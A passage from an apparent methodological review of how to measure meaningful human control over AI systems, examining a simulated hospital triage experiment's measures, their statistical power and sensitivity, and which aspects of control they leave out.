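The research on freeze probes is also less independent than its volume suggests. Endsley, who first proposed SAGAT, also wrote *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2019), which compared SAGAT with questions asked during the task. Moens and colleagues caution that the evidence for the technique's validity comes from very few reviews, although these cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers.

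Outside a simulator, freezing is rarely an option, since nobody can stop an emergency department for two minutes to ask questions.

### Replays and logs

A replay lets researchers ask questions after the task without relying only on people's memory. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest reconstructing the context of a decision, having the participant make the decision again, and interviewing them about it. SafeTeam describes a similar method in which people review the events, identify the decision points and explain their reasoning. It gives both this method and freeze probes its highest ratings for expertise and time. Someone has to record the task, and the interviewer needs help from people who understand the events.

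Replaying all 64 triage decisions, with questions in between, could easily double a participant's time on the task, so a study would probably replay only a few. The participant also knows by then how the round ended, which may influence their explanation.

Automatic logs take the least effort to collect, because the simulation has to register every decision anyway. SafeTeam rates counts of accepted suggestions and human interventions as quick and suitable for novices. Logging does not interrupt participants or take up their time. But logs lack context and reasoning, and the counts also vary with workload and emotion. For example, a log showing that someone in the divided design left eight patients with the agent would not show why. In the interviews by van der Waa and colleagues, one professional had left patients with the agent deliberately so that they would get care sooner. Two others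 had done so without reading the agent's explanations, because reading them took too long.

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a growing trend towards measuring teamwork unobtrusively and almost in real time. Researchers mostly use communication data for this, and look more at the pattern of messages than at their content. This suits teams that talk a lot, but the triage agent and its human exchange little beyond clicks and short texts. The report also describes a growing number of competing measures of trust and of people's understanding of AI systems. Researchers still have to establish how reliable and valid these measures are, so borrowing one may save less work than it appears to.

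The following table compares the methods, with figures from the triage studies where they exist.

| Method | Participants' time | Experts' time | Reference standard | Disturbance of the task | Adaptation to a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with recall of four decisions | 8 ratings per round | none | none | none during the round | reword and test the questions |
| Simple value questions | 4 to 8 answers, once | none | the participant's own answers | none during the round | choose new factors and a scoring rule |
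| Expert judges cases in advance | none | 3 hours for 64 cards | the expert's verdicts | none | new guidelines, cases and expert session |
| Expert judges decisions in context | none | about 3 hours per participant | the expert's verdicts | none | new guidelines and expert; a record of each situation |
| Thinking aloud and interview | about 2 hours, including the task | about 2 hours per participant, plus analysis | none | talking takes time; effect unknown | new interview guide |
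| Freeze probes | up to 2 minutes per freeze, plus practice | a panel to write the questions | correct answers for each freeze | stops the task; no harm to performance in 11 studies | new task analysis and questions |
| Replay with questions | up to as long as the task again | high, for interviews and analysis | none for explanations | none during the round | a recording and new questions |
| Automatic logs | none | none for simple counts | only for scoring right and wrong | none | decide which events to count |

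## Sensitivity: whether the measures detect differences between team designs

A measure that gives the same reading under every team design is useless for choosing between them, even if it takes almost no effort to use. Van den Bosch and colleagues report in their abstract that their measures were sensitive enough to detect the effects of team design. The published numbers support this for normative control but not for subjective control. The moral score has a problem that better questions about values would not solve.

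### What makes a difference detectable

Suppose a hospital has 21 radiologists read scans under two team designs and compares how often they follow the protocol. Its chance of detecting a difference depends on how large the true difference is, how much scores vary for other reasons, and how many radiologists and decisions it observes. An improvement is also hard to detect when scores are already near the top of the scale. If the radiologists follow the protocol in 98% of cases under the first design, the second can raise that by at most two percentage points.

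*Statistical power* is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%. Lakens (2013) explains in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that this convention, together with the 5% significance threshold, treats a false alarm as four times as serious as a missed effect. For someone testing whether a new design weakens human control, a missed effect may be the more serious error.

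For 21 people who each work under both designs, the smallest difference that a study can detect with 80% power follows from two steps. A paired comparison of 21 people is significant at the 5% level if t is above 2.086. Since t = d × √n, the observed effect size has to be at least

2.086 / √21 = 0.46.

*The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* calls this the critical effect size, the smallest one that can reach significance with a given sample and test. But a true difference of exactly 0.46 would produce an observed difference above 0.46 only about half the time, because chance pushes the result up as often as down. To clear the bar in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher:

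(2.086 + 0.84) / √21 = 0.64.

A study with 21 participants is therefore likely to detect only fairly large differences. It would have 95% power if the true difference were about 0.83. Detecting a difference of 0.5 with 80% power takes 34 participants, 0.3 takes 90, and 0.2 takes 199. In *Sample Size Justification*, Lakens recommends that researchers whose sample is limited by time or money report such figures, so that readers can see which effects the study could have missed. The triage paper doesn't report them, though it acknowledges that its sample is not very large.

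These effect sizes are relative to noise, so a researcher can also make a difference easier to detect by reducing the noise. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019), in *Power contours*, split the noise into two parts:

σ = √(σ_b² + σ_w² / k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the participants' scores, σ_b is how much people truly differ from one another, σ_w is how much one person varies from decision to decision, and k is the number of decisions per person. Increasing k reduces only the contribution of σ_w to σ.

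For guideline compliance in the triage task, the second part is large. If each decision has a 54% chance of complying, which was the overall average, then luck alone gives a share out of 16 decisions a standard deviation of about 12.5 percentage points. The difference between two such shares has a standard deviation of 17.6 points. Even if a design helped every participant equally, the smallest difference that the experiment could detect with 80% power would be about

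0.64 × 17.6 = 11 points,

or just under two patients out of 16. This is a rough figure, because it treats decisions as independent and patients as equally difficult.

If people also differ in how much a design helps them, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the smallest detectable difference rises to 13 points. Quadrupling the number of decisions per round would lower it to about 9 points, or quadrupling the number of participants would lower it to about 6. Adding participants helps more, but they are harder to find than extra patient cards.

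Baker and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. In one data set, 504 people played a card game in which they chose between good and bad decks. With 5 choices per person, researchers would have needed about 400 people for 80% power. With 40 choices per person, 200 people would have been enough, and more choices hardly helped. In all eight data sets they analysed, each person varied more from trial to trial than people differed from each other.

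An example from Lakens shows how much a within-subjects design can reduce noise. Two sets of scores average 7.7 and 8.7. The one-point difference accounts for 26% of the relevant variation if the scores come from separate groups, and 71% if they come from the same people.

Larger studies of human control exist, but they use simpler tasks. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) had 780 people read about an AI triage tool that misclassifies a patient, who then dies, and rate how responsible various parties were. In the second of its two experiments, with 520 people, blame for the hospital's IT staff and board depended on whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. The effects accounted for only 2.1% and 3.4% of the variation, or differences of roughly 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, but both were clearly significant. A paired study with 21 people would detect a difference of 0.3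 standard deviations only about a quarter of the time.

In the first experiment of that research, with 260 people, ratings differed little between designs where a nurse had to authorise each decision and those where the nurse could only step in. Each group had about 87 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference below 0.4. The participants also judged other people's control in a story rather than exercising control themselves. Van den Bosch and colleagues chose an interactive task because they consider such passive methods less suitable for studying control.

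### The results

The table gives the overall test for each measure in the triage experiment, with p-values calculated from the published test statistics. The χ² values come from Friedman tests, which rank the conditions for each participant and check whether some consistently rank higher. The F values come from analyses of variance, which compare the differences between conditions with random variation.

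| Measure | Overall test | p | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessed control | χ²(3) = 6.17 | 0.10 | no significant difference |
| Contentment with decisions | χ²(3) = 3.74 | 0.29 | no significant difference; average 3.1 out of 5 |
| Moral load | χ²(3) = 9.44 | 0.02 | lowest in the autonomous design |
| Liking of the task | χ²(2) = 10.3 | 0.006 | lowest in the autonomous design |
| Believability of the task | χ²(2) = 9.46 | 0.009 | lowest in the autonomous design |
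| Guideline compliance (normative control) | F(3,60) = 18.79 | < 0.001 | 54% overall; highest in the divided design, lowest in the baseline |
| Moral control | F(3,18) = 2.49 | 0.09 | baseline −0.02, advice 0.12, divided −0.22, autonomous −0.14 |
| Surviving patients | F(3,18) = 33.7 | < 0.001 | highest in the advice and divided designs |

The two measures of subjective control, in the first two rows, show no significant effect of team design, and neither does the moral score. Of the three components of control, only normative control differed between the designs.

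### Compliance with the guidelines

The overall test shows only that some of the four conditions differ, so Van den Bosch and colleagues compared them in pairs to find out which. Dividing each published t by √21 gives the effect size d, which *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes as a signal-to-noise ratio. For example, the advice design differed from the baseline with t = 3.15, so d = 3.15 / 4.58 = 0.69.

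Four conditions make six pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level makes it more likely that at least one result is significant by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083. An asterisk in the next table marks the differences that meet this threshold. For moral load, the paper gives a Z value for each pair instead of t.

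| Conditions compared | Compliance (d) | Surviving patients (d) | Moral load (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and advice | 0.69* | 1.55* | 0.82 |
| Baseline and divided | 1.22* | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Baseline and autonomous | 0.34 | 0.44 | 2.48 |
| Advice and divided | 0.72* | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Advice and autonomous | 0.60 | 1.88* | 2.86* |
| Divided and autonomous | 1.83* | 1.08* | 2.91* |

Van den Bosch and colleagues report five of the six differences in compliance as significant, and four of them remain so after the Bonferroni correction. The exception is the difference between the advice and autonomous designs (p = 0.012), which matters because the abstract says that people complied better when an agent advised them. However, all five are significant under Holm's method, which controls the risk of a false alarm equally well but is less likely to miss a real difference. It compares the smallest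 p-value with 0.05 / 6, the next with 0.05 / 5 and so on, and stops at the first failure.

The compliance score clearly detects differences between team designs. The divided and autonomous designs differ by 1.83 standard deviations, nearly three times the difference the experiment could detect with 80% power. The smaller effects are probably somewhat exaggerated, because only observed differences above 0.46 standard deviations could reach significance. Baker and colleagues note that studies with low power tend to overestimate the effects they detect.

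The lack of a significant difference between the baseline and the autonomous design is weak evidence that the two don't differ, because an experiment of this size would miss a true effect as large as the observed 0.34 about two times in three.

A more serious doubt is whether the team designs caused the differences, because each condition had its own patients. The tests allow for variation between participants but not for variation between series of patients. Suppose one series contained two patients whom almost everyone sends to an approved destination, and another contained two whom almost everyone sends to a wrong one. Participants' scores would then differ between the two series by 2/16, or 12.5 points, whatever the team design. By the rough calculation above, that is more than the smallest difference the experiment could detect. Recruiting more participants would make this false effect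 look more certain, because they would all see the same unequal series.

The divided and autonomous designs differed most in compliance, even though the agent used the same scoring formula in both. The people in the divided design may have corrected for the formula's faults by taking over patients or by handling the hard cases well. Their series may also have suited the guidelines better. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but running the autonomous agent on both series could test the second.

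Survival also varied strongly between conditions. The overall test was even clearer than for compliance, and three pairwise differences remain significant after Bonferroni correction (four with Holm's method). The overall difference in the health of surviving patients was barely significant (F(3,18) = 3.24, p just below 0.05), and neither of the two reported pairwise differences remains significant after correction. These performance measures have the same problem with unequal patient series, but they show that 21 participants were enough to detect large effects in this task.

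### The case for subjective control

Van den Bosch and colleagues report in their results that team design did not affect how much control participants experienced. In the abstract, however, they write that participants in the advice and divided designs felt more engaged, "were able to exercise more control", and complied better with the guidelines. If "more control" means subjective control, the two measures designed for it don't support the claim. If it means normative control, the sentence reports the compliance result twice.

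The paper's conclusion also calls the subjective measures sensitive enough, citing the autonomous design, which participants found less believable, less engaging and less morally demanding. It adds that people are more likely to be discontented with the agent's decisions in that design. Contentment was lowest there, but with p = 0.29, chance could easily have produced the difference.

Liking and believability are opinions about the task. A participant who feels no less in control may still enjoy a round less because there is nothing to do, or doubt that a hospital would let software decide alone.

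The case for counting moral load is stronger, because its four statements came from the questionnaire on control that van der Waa and colleagues had used. If the later experiment had kept the whole questionnaire, its scale for subjective control would have included the answers that differed between designs. One of those items also changed in the expected direction in the earlier study. The health professionals' average agreement that they felt responsible for the patients fell from 4.58 with the advice design to 4.16 with the divided design, though with only seven people this is weak evidence at best.

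But it's unclear what a low moral load means for control. Less responsibility suggests less control, while less discomfort with one's choices, another of the four statements, would seem to suggest more. A lower combined score in the autonomous design could therefore count for or against that design, depending on the statement considered. Three of the four statements are also about choices the participant made. In the autonomous design the agent made every choice, so participants had little reason to agree with those statements. The scale may simply have detected that the agent was deciding, which the researchers already knew.

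The evidence is also weaker than the paper reports. For a χ² with two degrees of freedom, p equals e^(−χ²/2), so the χ² values of 10.3 for liking and 9.46 for believability give p-values of 0.006 and 0.009. The paper reports both as below 0.001. It also reports p < 0.01 for the difference in believability between the advice and autonomous designs, but the Z value of 2.3 corresponds to about 0.02. All three corrected p-values are still below 0.05, so the errors exaggerate the strength of the results but don't reverse them.

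There were six such ratings: liking, difficulty, believability, moral load, self-assessed control and contentment. If team design affected none of them and the tests were independent, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one significant result. Only liking remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests, while both liking and believability do under Holm's method. Moral load, the only one of these three with a plausible link to control, is not significant under either method. The researchers could have avoided this problem by specifying, before they collected data, which ratings would count as subjective control.

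None of this proves that the questionnaire on self-assessed control is insensitive. Its p-value of 0.10 comes from 19 participants, and the paper does not explain why two are missing. The Friedman test has its own effect size, Kendall's W, which runs from 0, when the conditions get equal average ranks, to 1, when all participants rank them in the same order:

W = χ² / (n × (number of conditions − 1)).

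For self-assessed control, W = 6.17 / (19 × 3) = 0.11. For moral load, also with 19 participants, W is 0.17. The difference is modest, yet the paper treats the moral load result as an effect and the self-assessed control result as no effect. If 25 participants had shown the same pattern as these 19, self-assessed control would have been significant too. For contentment, W is only 0.06, and reaching significance would have taken 44 participants.

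The subjective results are therefore inconclusive. The designs may have felt much the same to people who had no medical training and met each design once. Or they may have felt different in ways that four general statements and four remembered decisions were too coarse to record. Distinguishing these possibilities would require more participants and at least one condition in which people clearly have less control, such as an agent that ignores some of their instructions. If questionnaire scores did not differ in that condition, the questionnaire would not be sensitive enough.

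### A check on the moral score

Van den Bosch and colleagues concede that their measure of moral control was not sensitive enough. Averaged over all four conditions, the score did not differ significantly from zero (F(1,20) = 0.45). They attribute this mainly to their direct questions about values.

The autonomous design provides a check on this explanation, because its agent applied the participant's answers to every patient. The score compares the agent's decisions with those same answers. Even if the answers were thoughtless, a working measure should therefore give a clearly positive score, but the average was −0.14.

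That figure is too far below zero to be just noise. The published standard deviation is 0.11, so the standard error is 0.11 / √21 = 0.024, and the average lies almost six standard errors below zero. The divided design, in which the agent used the same answers for its share of the patients, also has an average below zero, at −0.22, or about two and a half standard errors. The test over all four conditions does not show this because the other two conditions have averages near zero and a much wider spread.

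Shallow answers can't explain a negative score in the autonomous design. The fault could lie in the scoring rule, which disregards how ill a patient is. Or symptom severity could dominate the decisions so heavily that values have little left to decide. An invented series of 16 patients helps to tell these two explanations apart. Eight patients are married and eight single, and they are otherwise alike: average fitness, aged 41 to 60, no healthcare workers. The participant's only preference is for married patients, so the agent adds 0.2 to their severity and subtracts 0.2 for the others. It then assigns them as follows:

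| Symptoms | Married | Single |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3 to intensive care | 3 to the ward |
| Moderate | 3 to the ward | 3 home |
| Mild | 2 home | 2 home |

This exactly fills the three intensive-care beds and the six ward beds. The agent followed the participant's preference wherever its formula allows, and severity does not dominate. If the participant had preferred single patients, 12 of the 16 patients would have gone elsewhere.

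With +1 for each married patient in intensive care and −1 for each one at home, and with single patients counted as unrelated to the preference, the obedient agent scores

(3 − 2) / 16 = 0.06.

An agent that ignored marital status would on average send 1.5 married patients to intensive care and 3.5 home, for a score of (1.5 − 3.5) / 16 = −0.13. The scores for full obedience and complete indifference thus differ by less than 0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1. The scores are low because more patients go home than to intensive care.

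The paper doesn't report how it scored patients without the preferred characteristic. If it mirrored the scoring, giving +1 for sending a single patient home, the obedient agent would get 0.38 and the indifferent one 0. The rule would then work better, but the score would still depend on the mix of patients. In a series with many more married patients than single ones, the shortage of beds would again make the score negative.

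The published scores vary widely compared with these gaps, with standard deviations of 0.55 for the baseline, 0.98 for the advice design and 0.40 for the divided design. If participants' scores in different conditions are unrelated, the experiment could detect a difference between the divided and autonomous designs only if it was at least about 0.27. A difference between the advice and autonomous designs would have to be at least about 0.63, which is larger than the gap between obedience and indifference under either version of the rule.

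The standard deviation of 0.98 is suspicious, because an average that must lie between −1 and +1 can hardly have one larger than 1. It could reach 0.98 only if nearly every participant made almost all 16 decisions in line with their values or almost all against them, which the limited number of beds makes practically impossible. Either the researchers calculated the score differently from their description, or the figure is wrong. Until they clarify this, the p-value of 0.09 for moral control deserves little weight.

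The scoring rule is the most likely cause for the autonomous design. Severity probably mattered more in the rounds where people made the decisions, because they had instructions to put the guidelines before their own values. It also mattered more in the 2021 version of the agent, where each preference changed a patient's score by only 0.25 and the thresholds were half a point from each level of severity. A participant with a single preference could therefore never change where a patient went.

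The explanation Van den Bosch and colleagues prefer may still be partly right for those human decisions. People who answered without much thought may have decided differently when a patient appeared on the screen.

A revised scoring rule would be easy to test because the agent follows fixed rules. The researchers could first run the agent on each series twice, once with a participant's stated preferences and once with the opposite ones, and calculate the moral score for each run. If the two scores hardly differed, the current rule could not detect control even under ideal conditions. They could then test, in the same way, a rule that compares only patients with equally severe symptoms who competed for the same bed, before recruiting anyone.

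## Coverage: which aspects of control a set of measures has to include

Even if all three triage scores worked perfectly, the set might still leave out something important. Van den Bosch and colleagues say in one place that measures should be complementary and in another that they should cover all relevant aspects, and a set can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

Suppose a hospital decides that a radiologist's control over the haemorrhage tool has just three aspects: understanding the tool, having time to overrule it, and following the clinical protocol. It considers two sets of measures.

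| Measures in the set | Understanding | Time | Protocol | Complementary | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quiz about the tool's errors, protocol audit | quiz | nothing | audit | yes | no |
| Two quizzes about the tool's errors, seconds per scan, protocol audit | both quizzes | seconds | audit | no | yes |

If the two quizzes always rank the radiologists in the same order, the second quiz adds nothing to coverage, though it may help the hospital check how reliable the first is.

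Data from the measures can show whether they are complementary, but no statistic calculated from a quiz and an audit would reveal that the hospital had omitted time as an aspect of control. To judge coverage, the hospital needs a list of aspects drawn up independently of the measures.

### Testing complementarity

The obvious way to check whether two measures overlap is to correlate them. A correlation near 1 means that people who score high on one also score high on the other, so one of the two is largely redundant. Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that the measures of subjective, normative and moral control are complementary, but they do not report the correlation between any two of them. They also write that the three kinds of control jointly influence a person's decisions and are not independent goals, which gives some reason to expect the scores to be related.

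With 21 participants, a correlation has to reach 0.43 to be significant. Noise makes this harder, because it pulls the observed correlation towards zero:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people. Suppose participants' true rates of compliance with the guidelines have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Luck adds about 12.5 points in a round of 16 decisions, so the reliability of the compliance score is

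10² / (10² + 12.5²) = 0.39.

If the contentment ratings had a reliability of 0.5 and their true correlation with compliance were 0.8, the experiment would on average observe

0.8 × √(0.39 × 0.5) = 0.35.

Two measures of nearly the same thing would then probably look unrelated. Detecting a correlation of 0.35 with 80% power takes about 61 participants. Measures that are mostly noise also correlate weakly, so a low correlation is poor evidence that two measures are complementary unless both are known to be reliable.

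The result can also depend on whether researchers compare conditions or trials within a condition. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reports an experiment in which 24 people overtook slower traffic in a driving simulator. Once in every trial, the car's automated steering headed for a motorcycle without warning. Each person drove four trials in which driver and automation pushed on the steering wheel at the same time, and four in which only one of them steered at any moment. When both steered together, drivers reacted faster to the failure and gave higher average ratings of their control. After the analysis accounted for the steering mode, however, slower reactions were associated with higher ratings.

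The researchers predicted 15 relations between ratings and behaviour, but the data confirmed only one. The more drivers had to steer against the automation, the less they felt that the car understood them. This suggests that ratings and behaviour capture mostly different things. But the analysis included all the behavioural metrics at once, so overlapping metrics could have hidden each other's relation to a rating. With 24 drivers, it could also have missed weak relations.

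A more convincing test is to look for one change that affects only the first measure and another that affects only the second. For example, giving radiologists more time per scan might reduce the pressure they feel without making them follow the protocol more often. Showing the protocol on screen might make them follow it more often without reducing the pressure.

The triage results contain a pattern like this. Compliance was higher with the advice design than in the baseline (d = 0.69), while moral load hardly differed (Z = 0.82). Moral load was lower with the autonomous design than in the baseline (Z = 2.48), while compliance did not differ significantly. This is the paper's best evidence of complementarity, but moral load is not one of the three components of control, and the drop in moral load is not significant after correction for six comparisons.

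Of the three components, only normative control responded to team design. This could mean that the measures are complementary, or that one is sensitive and the other two are not. The divided design had the highest compliance and the lowest moral score, which suggests a conflict between the guidelines and people's own values, but the moral score has faults and the result may just be an artefact of the scoring rule.

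### Aspects close to the operator

Several groups of researchers have proposed lists of what meaningful human control involves. Van den Bosch and colleagues themselves collect four requirements from earlier work:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about deploying the technology
- they have enough information to check what the system does, in its context
- developers test the technology extensively, and operators receive proper training
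- explicit links connect the technology's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The three triage components come instead from a team leader's intentions. Van den Bosch and colleagues don't explain how the components relate to the four requirements, but they say the components may not cover every aspect of control.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four "actionable properties" that a system of people and AI should have, to turn tracking and tracing into something engineers can work with. One property repeats the demand for explicit links to responsible people but requires links in two directions. A *forward link* means people who make a morally significant decision know at that moment that they are responsible for it, even if a machine carries it out. A *backward link* means an investigator who starts from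 an outcome can readily find the human decisions behind it. The hospital might have only the forward link if its radiologists feel fully responsible for every diagnosis but nobody can reconstruct who set the threshold at which the tool flags a scan.

Another property is the match between ability, authority and responsibility. People should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform, and responsibility only for tasks they have authority over. A manager who signs off on hiring software's recommendations without examining the candidates has the authority to decide but lacks the ability to decide well. Ability also requires enough time to act. A driver whose car alerts them at the last second is only formally in charge, as is a manager who sees the hiring software's assessments after the selection is over.

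People and AI should also have compatible representations of each other, the task and the surroundings. If a driver believes that the car is steering while the car relies on the driver to steer, nobody is steering. Gaube and colleagues divide the human side into three steps: the relevant information has to be available, the person has to notice it, and the person has to interpret it correctly. The haemorrhage tool might not display how uncertain its result is, or the radiologist might overlook that figure or mistake a probability of 60% for near certainty. Each failure could lead to the same wrong diagnosis, but the hospital would need a different remedy for each.

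The remaining property is an explicit "moral operational design domain", the set of situations in which a system can work and ought to. Engineers of automated vehicles already specify the roads and weather that a car can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits. Their example is a hammer, which can serve as a weapon but ought not to. The triage agent would cross such a limit if it denied someone an ordinary ward bed for being single, which the official Dutch protocol does not allow.

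Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. A system may have each to a greater or lesser degree, but one that lacks even one property is not under meaningful human control. On this view, a set of measures that ignores one property could give good scores to a system that is not under such control.

### Aspects beyond the operator and the moment

The people around the operator also have to keep control, often on a longer timescale. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the *real-time* layer, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. In the *systemic* layer, a developer tracks the tool's performance over many patients and retrains the tool if its performance deteriorates. In the *compliance* layer, someone such as a hospital's compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by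 ordering retraining on the basis of patient reports. Some harms are visible only in the systemic and compliance layers, because no single scan can reveal that a tool misses slightly more bleeds in one group of patients than in another.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, extends the circle further, to regulators and society. Calvert reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, consulted six experts about related concepts, and derived a set of operational principles. Some restate tracking and tracing or call for a clear division of roles between human and machine. Others add aspects that the shorter lists leave out:

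- *updating*, because control changes when users gain experience, software learns, or designers and regulators change the system
- *involvement of stakeholders* in both design and evaluation, so that the system reflects more than the operator's values
- *redundancy*, a safeguard that takes effect when the operator or the machine fails.

Calvert notes that redundancy was not previously part of the theory of meaningful human control. Updating matters for measurement because a result describes the system only as it was on the day of the test. For example, a radiologist who checks the tool carefully in the first week may trust it blindly after six months.

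Measurements taken during a task can also miss control exercised before it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of a research-group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would lose the benefit of delegating if she approved each message, and would miss breaches of confidence if she reviewed only overall patterns. She therefore sets rules, values and conditions under which the agent must consult her, later inspects what it did, and refines the rules. Such an arrangement can fail in specification, translation, compliance or inspection.

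In the autonomous triage design, misreading the question about age would be a failure of specification, and the default that favours the young, contrary to a participant's stated view, is a failure of translation. Participants also could not inspect the results and revise their instructions.

All these lists rest on researchers' judgement. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed theirs by brainstorming across disciplines, and the framework of Gaube and colleagues grew out of discussions at a research seminar. The lists are also not independent. Calvert works at the same university as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, and three people co-wrote both the three-layer framework and the paper on anticipatory oversight. Agreement between the lists therefore shows that an aspect seems important to people in this field. None of the lists comes with a test of whether systems with the listed aspects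 are easier to control.

### What the triage measures leave out

The next table merges the lists into 13 aspects and compares them with the three triage measures.

| Aspect | Subjective control | Normative control | Moral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview of the task | yes, one statement | no | no |
| Understanding of the agent | no | no | no |
| Time to intervene | partly: felt time pressure | no | no |
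| Authority to overrule the agent | no | no | no |
| Compliance with outside rules | no | yes | no |
| Influence of the operator's values | partly: contentment with four decisions | no | intended, but the score is faulty |
| Limits on what the agent may decide | no | partly, where the guidelines set them | no |
| Instructions before the task and their revision | no | no | partly: instructions only |
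| Awareness of responsibility | no | no | no |
| Links from outcomes back to human decisions | no | no | no |
| Testing and training | no | no | no |
| Decisions by designers and organisations | no | no | no |
| Safeguards if the human or the agent fails | no | no | no |

Seven of the 13 aspects have no measure. That count means little, because someone else could divide the rows differently. Some gaps matter more than others.

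Whether a gap matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The driving experiment included questions on three of the four properties proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. It left out the fourth, the moral operational design domain, because it was the same in both steering modes. This is reasonable in a comparison, since an aspect that does not vary cannot explain why one design gives people more control than another. That reason does not apply when a regulator has to decide whether a single system gives people enough control.

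By this standard, the triage study could leave out the designers' decisions because the same researchers had built all the conditions, but a hospital that wanted to buy the system would have to include them. The designers decided which symptoms qualify for intensive care, what the agent does when a participant has no preference about age, and that its advice should come from ten lay people. These choices affect every patient, and a participant could do little about them. Scores from the task measure only the team, so an evaluator would have to cover the designers' decisions by examining documents and interviewing the people responsible.

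Authority, time and understanding are more serious omissions, because they probably differed between the team designs. Participants could take patients back from the agent in the divided design but could not stop it in the autonomous one. None of the three measures directly records this, the most obvious difference in control between the two designs.

The statement about time measures whether participants felt pressure when making their choices. It does not measure how long they had to stop the agent after learning what it was about to do. Someone may feel no pressure because the agent decides everything before they can react. Researchers can measure this aspect through behaviour, as the driving experiment did by recording how long drivers took to respond after the automation began to swerve and how close in time the car came to hitting the motorcycle. This time margin was larger when driver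 and automation steered together.

When van den Bosch and colleagues introduce subjective control, they suggest asking whether there was enough time to monitor the team, whether the relevant information was available, and whether the person had the skill and training to understand what was going on. But their questionnaire has no question about skill, training or understanding of the agent. It would therefore not have revealed the health professionals' mistake about where the agent's advice came from, which van der Waa and colleagues discovered only through interviews.

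Awareness of responsibility is a smaller gap. The researchers could fill it without adding a statement, by moving the one about feeling responsible from moral load back to subjective control.

None of the lists in the table includes the feeling of control as a separate aspect either, although the triage study measured it. The lists cover whether people have information, time, authority and awareness of their responsibility, and a feeling of control is at most a sign of these.

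### The objection that no list can be complete

Some critics doubt that better lists would help, because the concept is too vague. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite Rebecca Crootof and Jovana Davidovic as complaining that its terms are imprecise. People could argue forever about what counts as an "informed decision", "sufficient information" or "proper training". *Human-controllable AI* (2025) summarises the work of Scott Robbins, who examines the words "meaningful", "human" and "control" separately. Longer lists have the same problem, because they explain control with words that also need explaining, such as "appropriate", "compatible" and "sufficient". Calvert observes that attempts to apply the concept have so far led to diverging interpretations.

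The vagueness is partly deliberate. *Command Responsibility* (2021) points out that an ambiguous term can help diplomats reach agreement. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, likewise sees benefits in an imprecise standard when states have to agree on rules for a new technology. But she wants an "interpretive floor", meaning that no reading of the term may weaken the existing laws of war. Those laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions.

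The objection that human control is a vague concept is stronger against thresholds than against lists of aspects to measure. Two experts can agree that a radiologist needs time to overrule an AI tool but disagree about whether ten seconds is enough. Their disagreement makes it hard to certify a system, but people can still measure the time and notice when an evaluation leaves it out. Because the concept is vague, however, no one can prove that a list is complete, since someone can always propose another aspect.

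Van den Bosch and colleagues reply that these questions need empirical study as well as conceptual analysis, because judging whether a person has meaningful control requires knowledge of the task, the team and the field of work. Researchers in very different fields reach a similar conclusion. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) treat the term as a placeholder and define it for weapons by asking what is wrong with machines that select and attack targets on their own. Such weapons might break the laws of war, leave nobody accountable and violate human dignity. According to Calvert, Amoroso and Tamburrini later derived three roles for the human from this: to act as a fail-safe, to attract accountability and to exercise moral agency. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) deals with authorship, which would have little relevance to an evaluation of a triage team. It asks what kind of control makes someone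 the author of a work that AI helped to produce, and finds that the answer depends on the concrete context and that clicking "regenerate" or rejecting an output does not settle it.

The driving experiment shows what the empirical work might look like. After the last trial, the researchers asked drivers to describe situations in which they did or did not have sufficient control, felt responsible, or understood the car. The drivers mentioned things that no general list contains, such as forces on the steering wheel that worked against them, the effort of readjusting after an abrupt takeover, and having no influence over speed. Two researchers sorted the answers into 57 factors and later merged these into 47. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on only 38 of the 57. Open questions can reveal aspects that researchers had not thought of, but the resulting list depends on who reads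 the answers. It also contains only what operators notice, so it will probably miss designers' decisions that they never heard about.

### What domain-specific lists cost

Results from different fields are hard to compare if every field draws up its own list. The driving questionnaire has seven statements, about sufficient control, mutual understanding, cooperation, responsibility, safety and trust. It shares none of them with the triage questionnaire on self-assessed control, although both studies use their ratings to assess how people experience control. The closest match is the driving statement about feeling responsible, but the triage study counts its counterpart under moral load. If one study found an average of 3.5 out of 5 and the other 7 out of 10, we could not tell whether physicians or drivers have more control.

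Having a different list of aspects for each field is a nuisance for researchers who want to combine results from many studies, and a bigger problem for regulators. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets the same duties for hiring software as for a diagnostic tool. If providers can argue that their field needs its own list, they can choose the aspects on which their product does well, and an inspector would then have to judge the list before judging the product.

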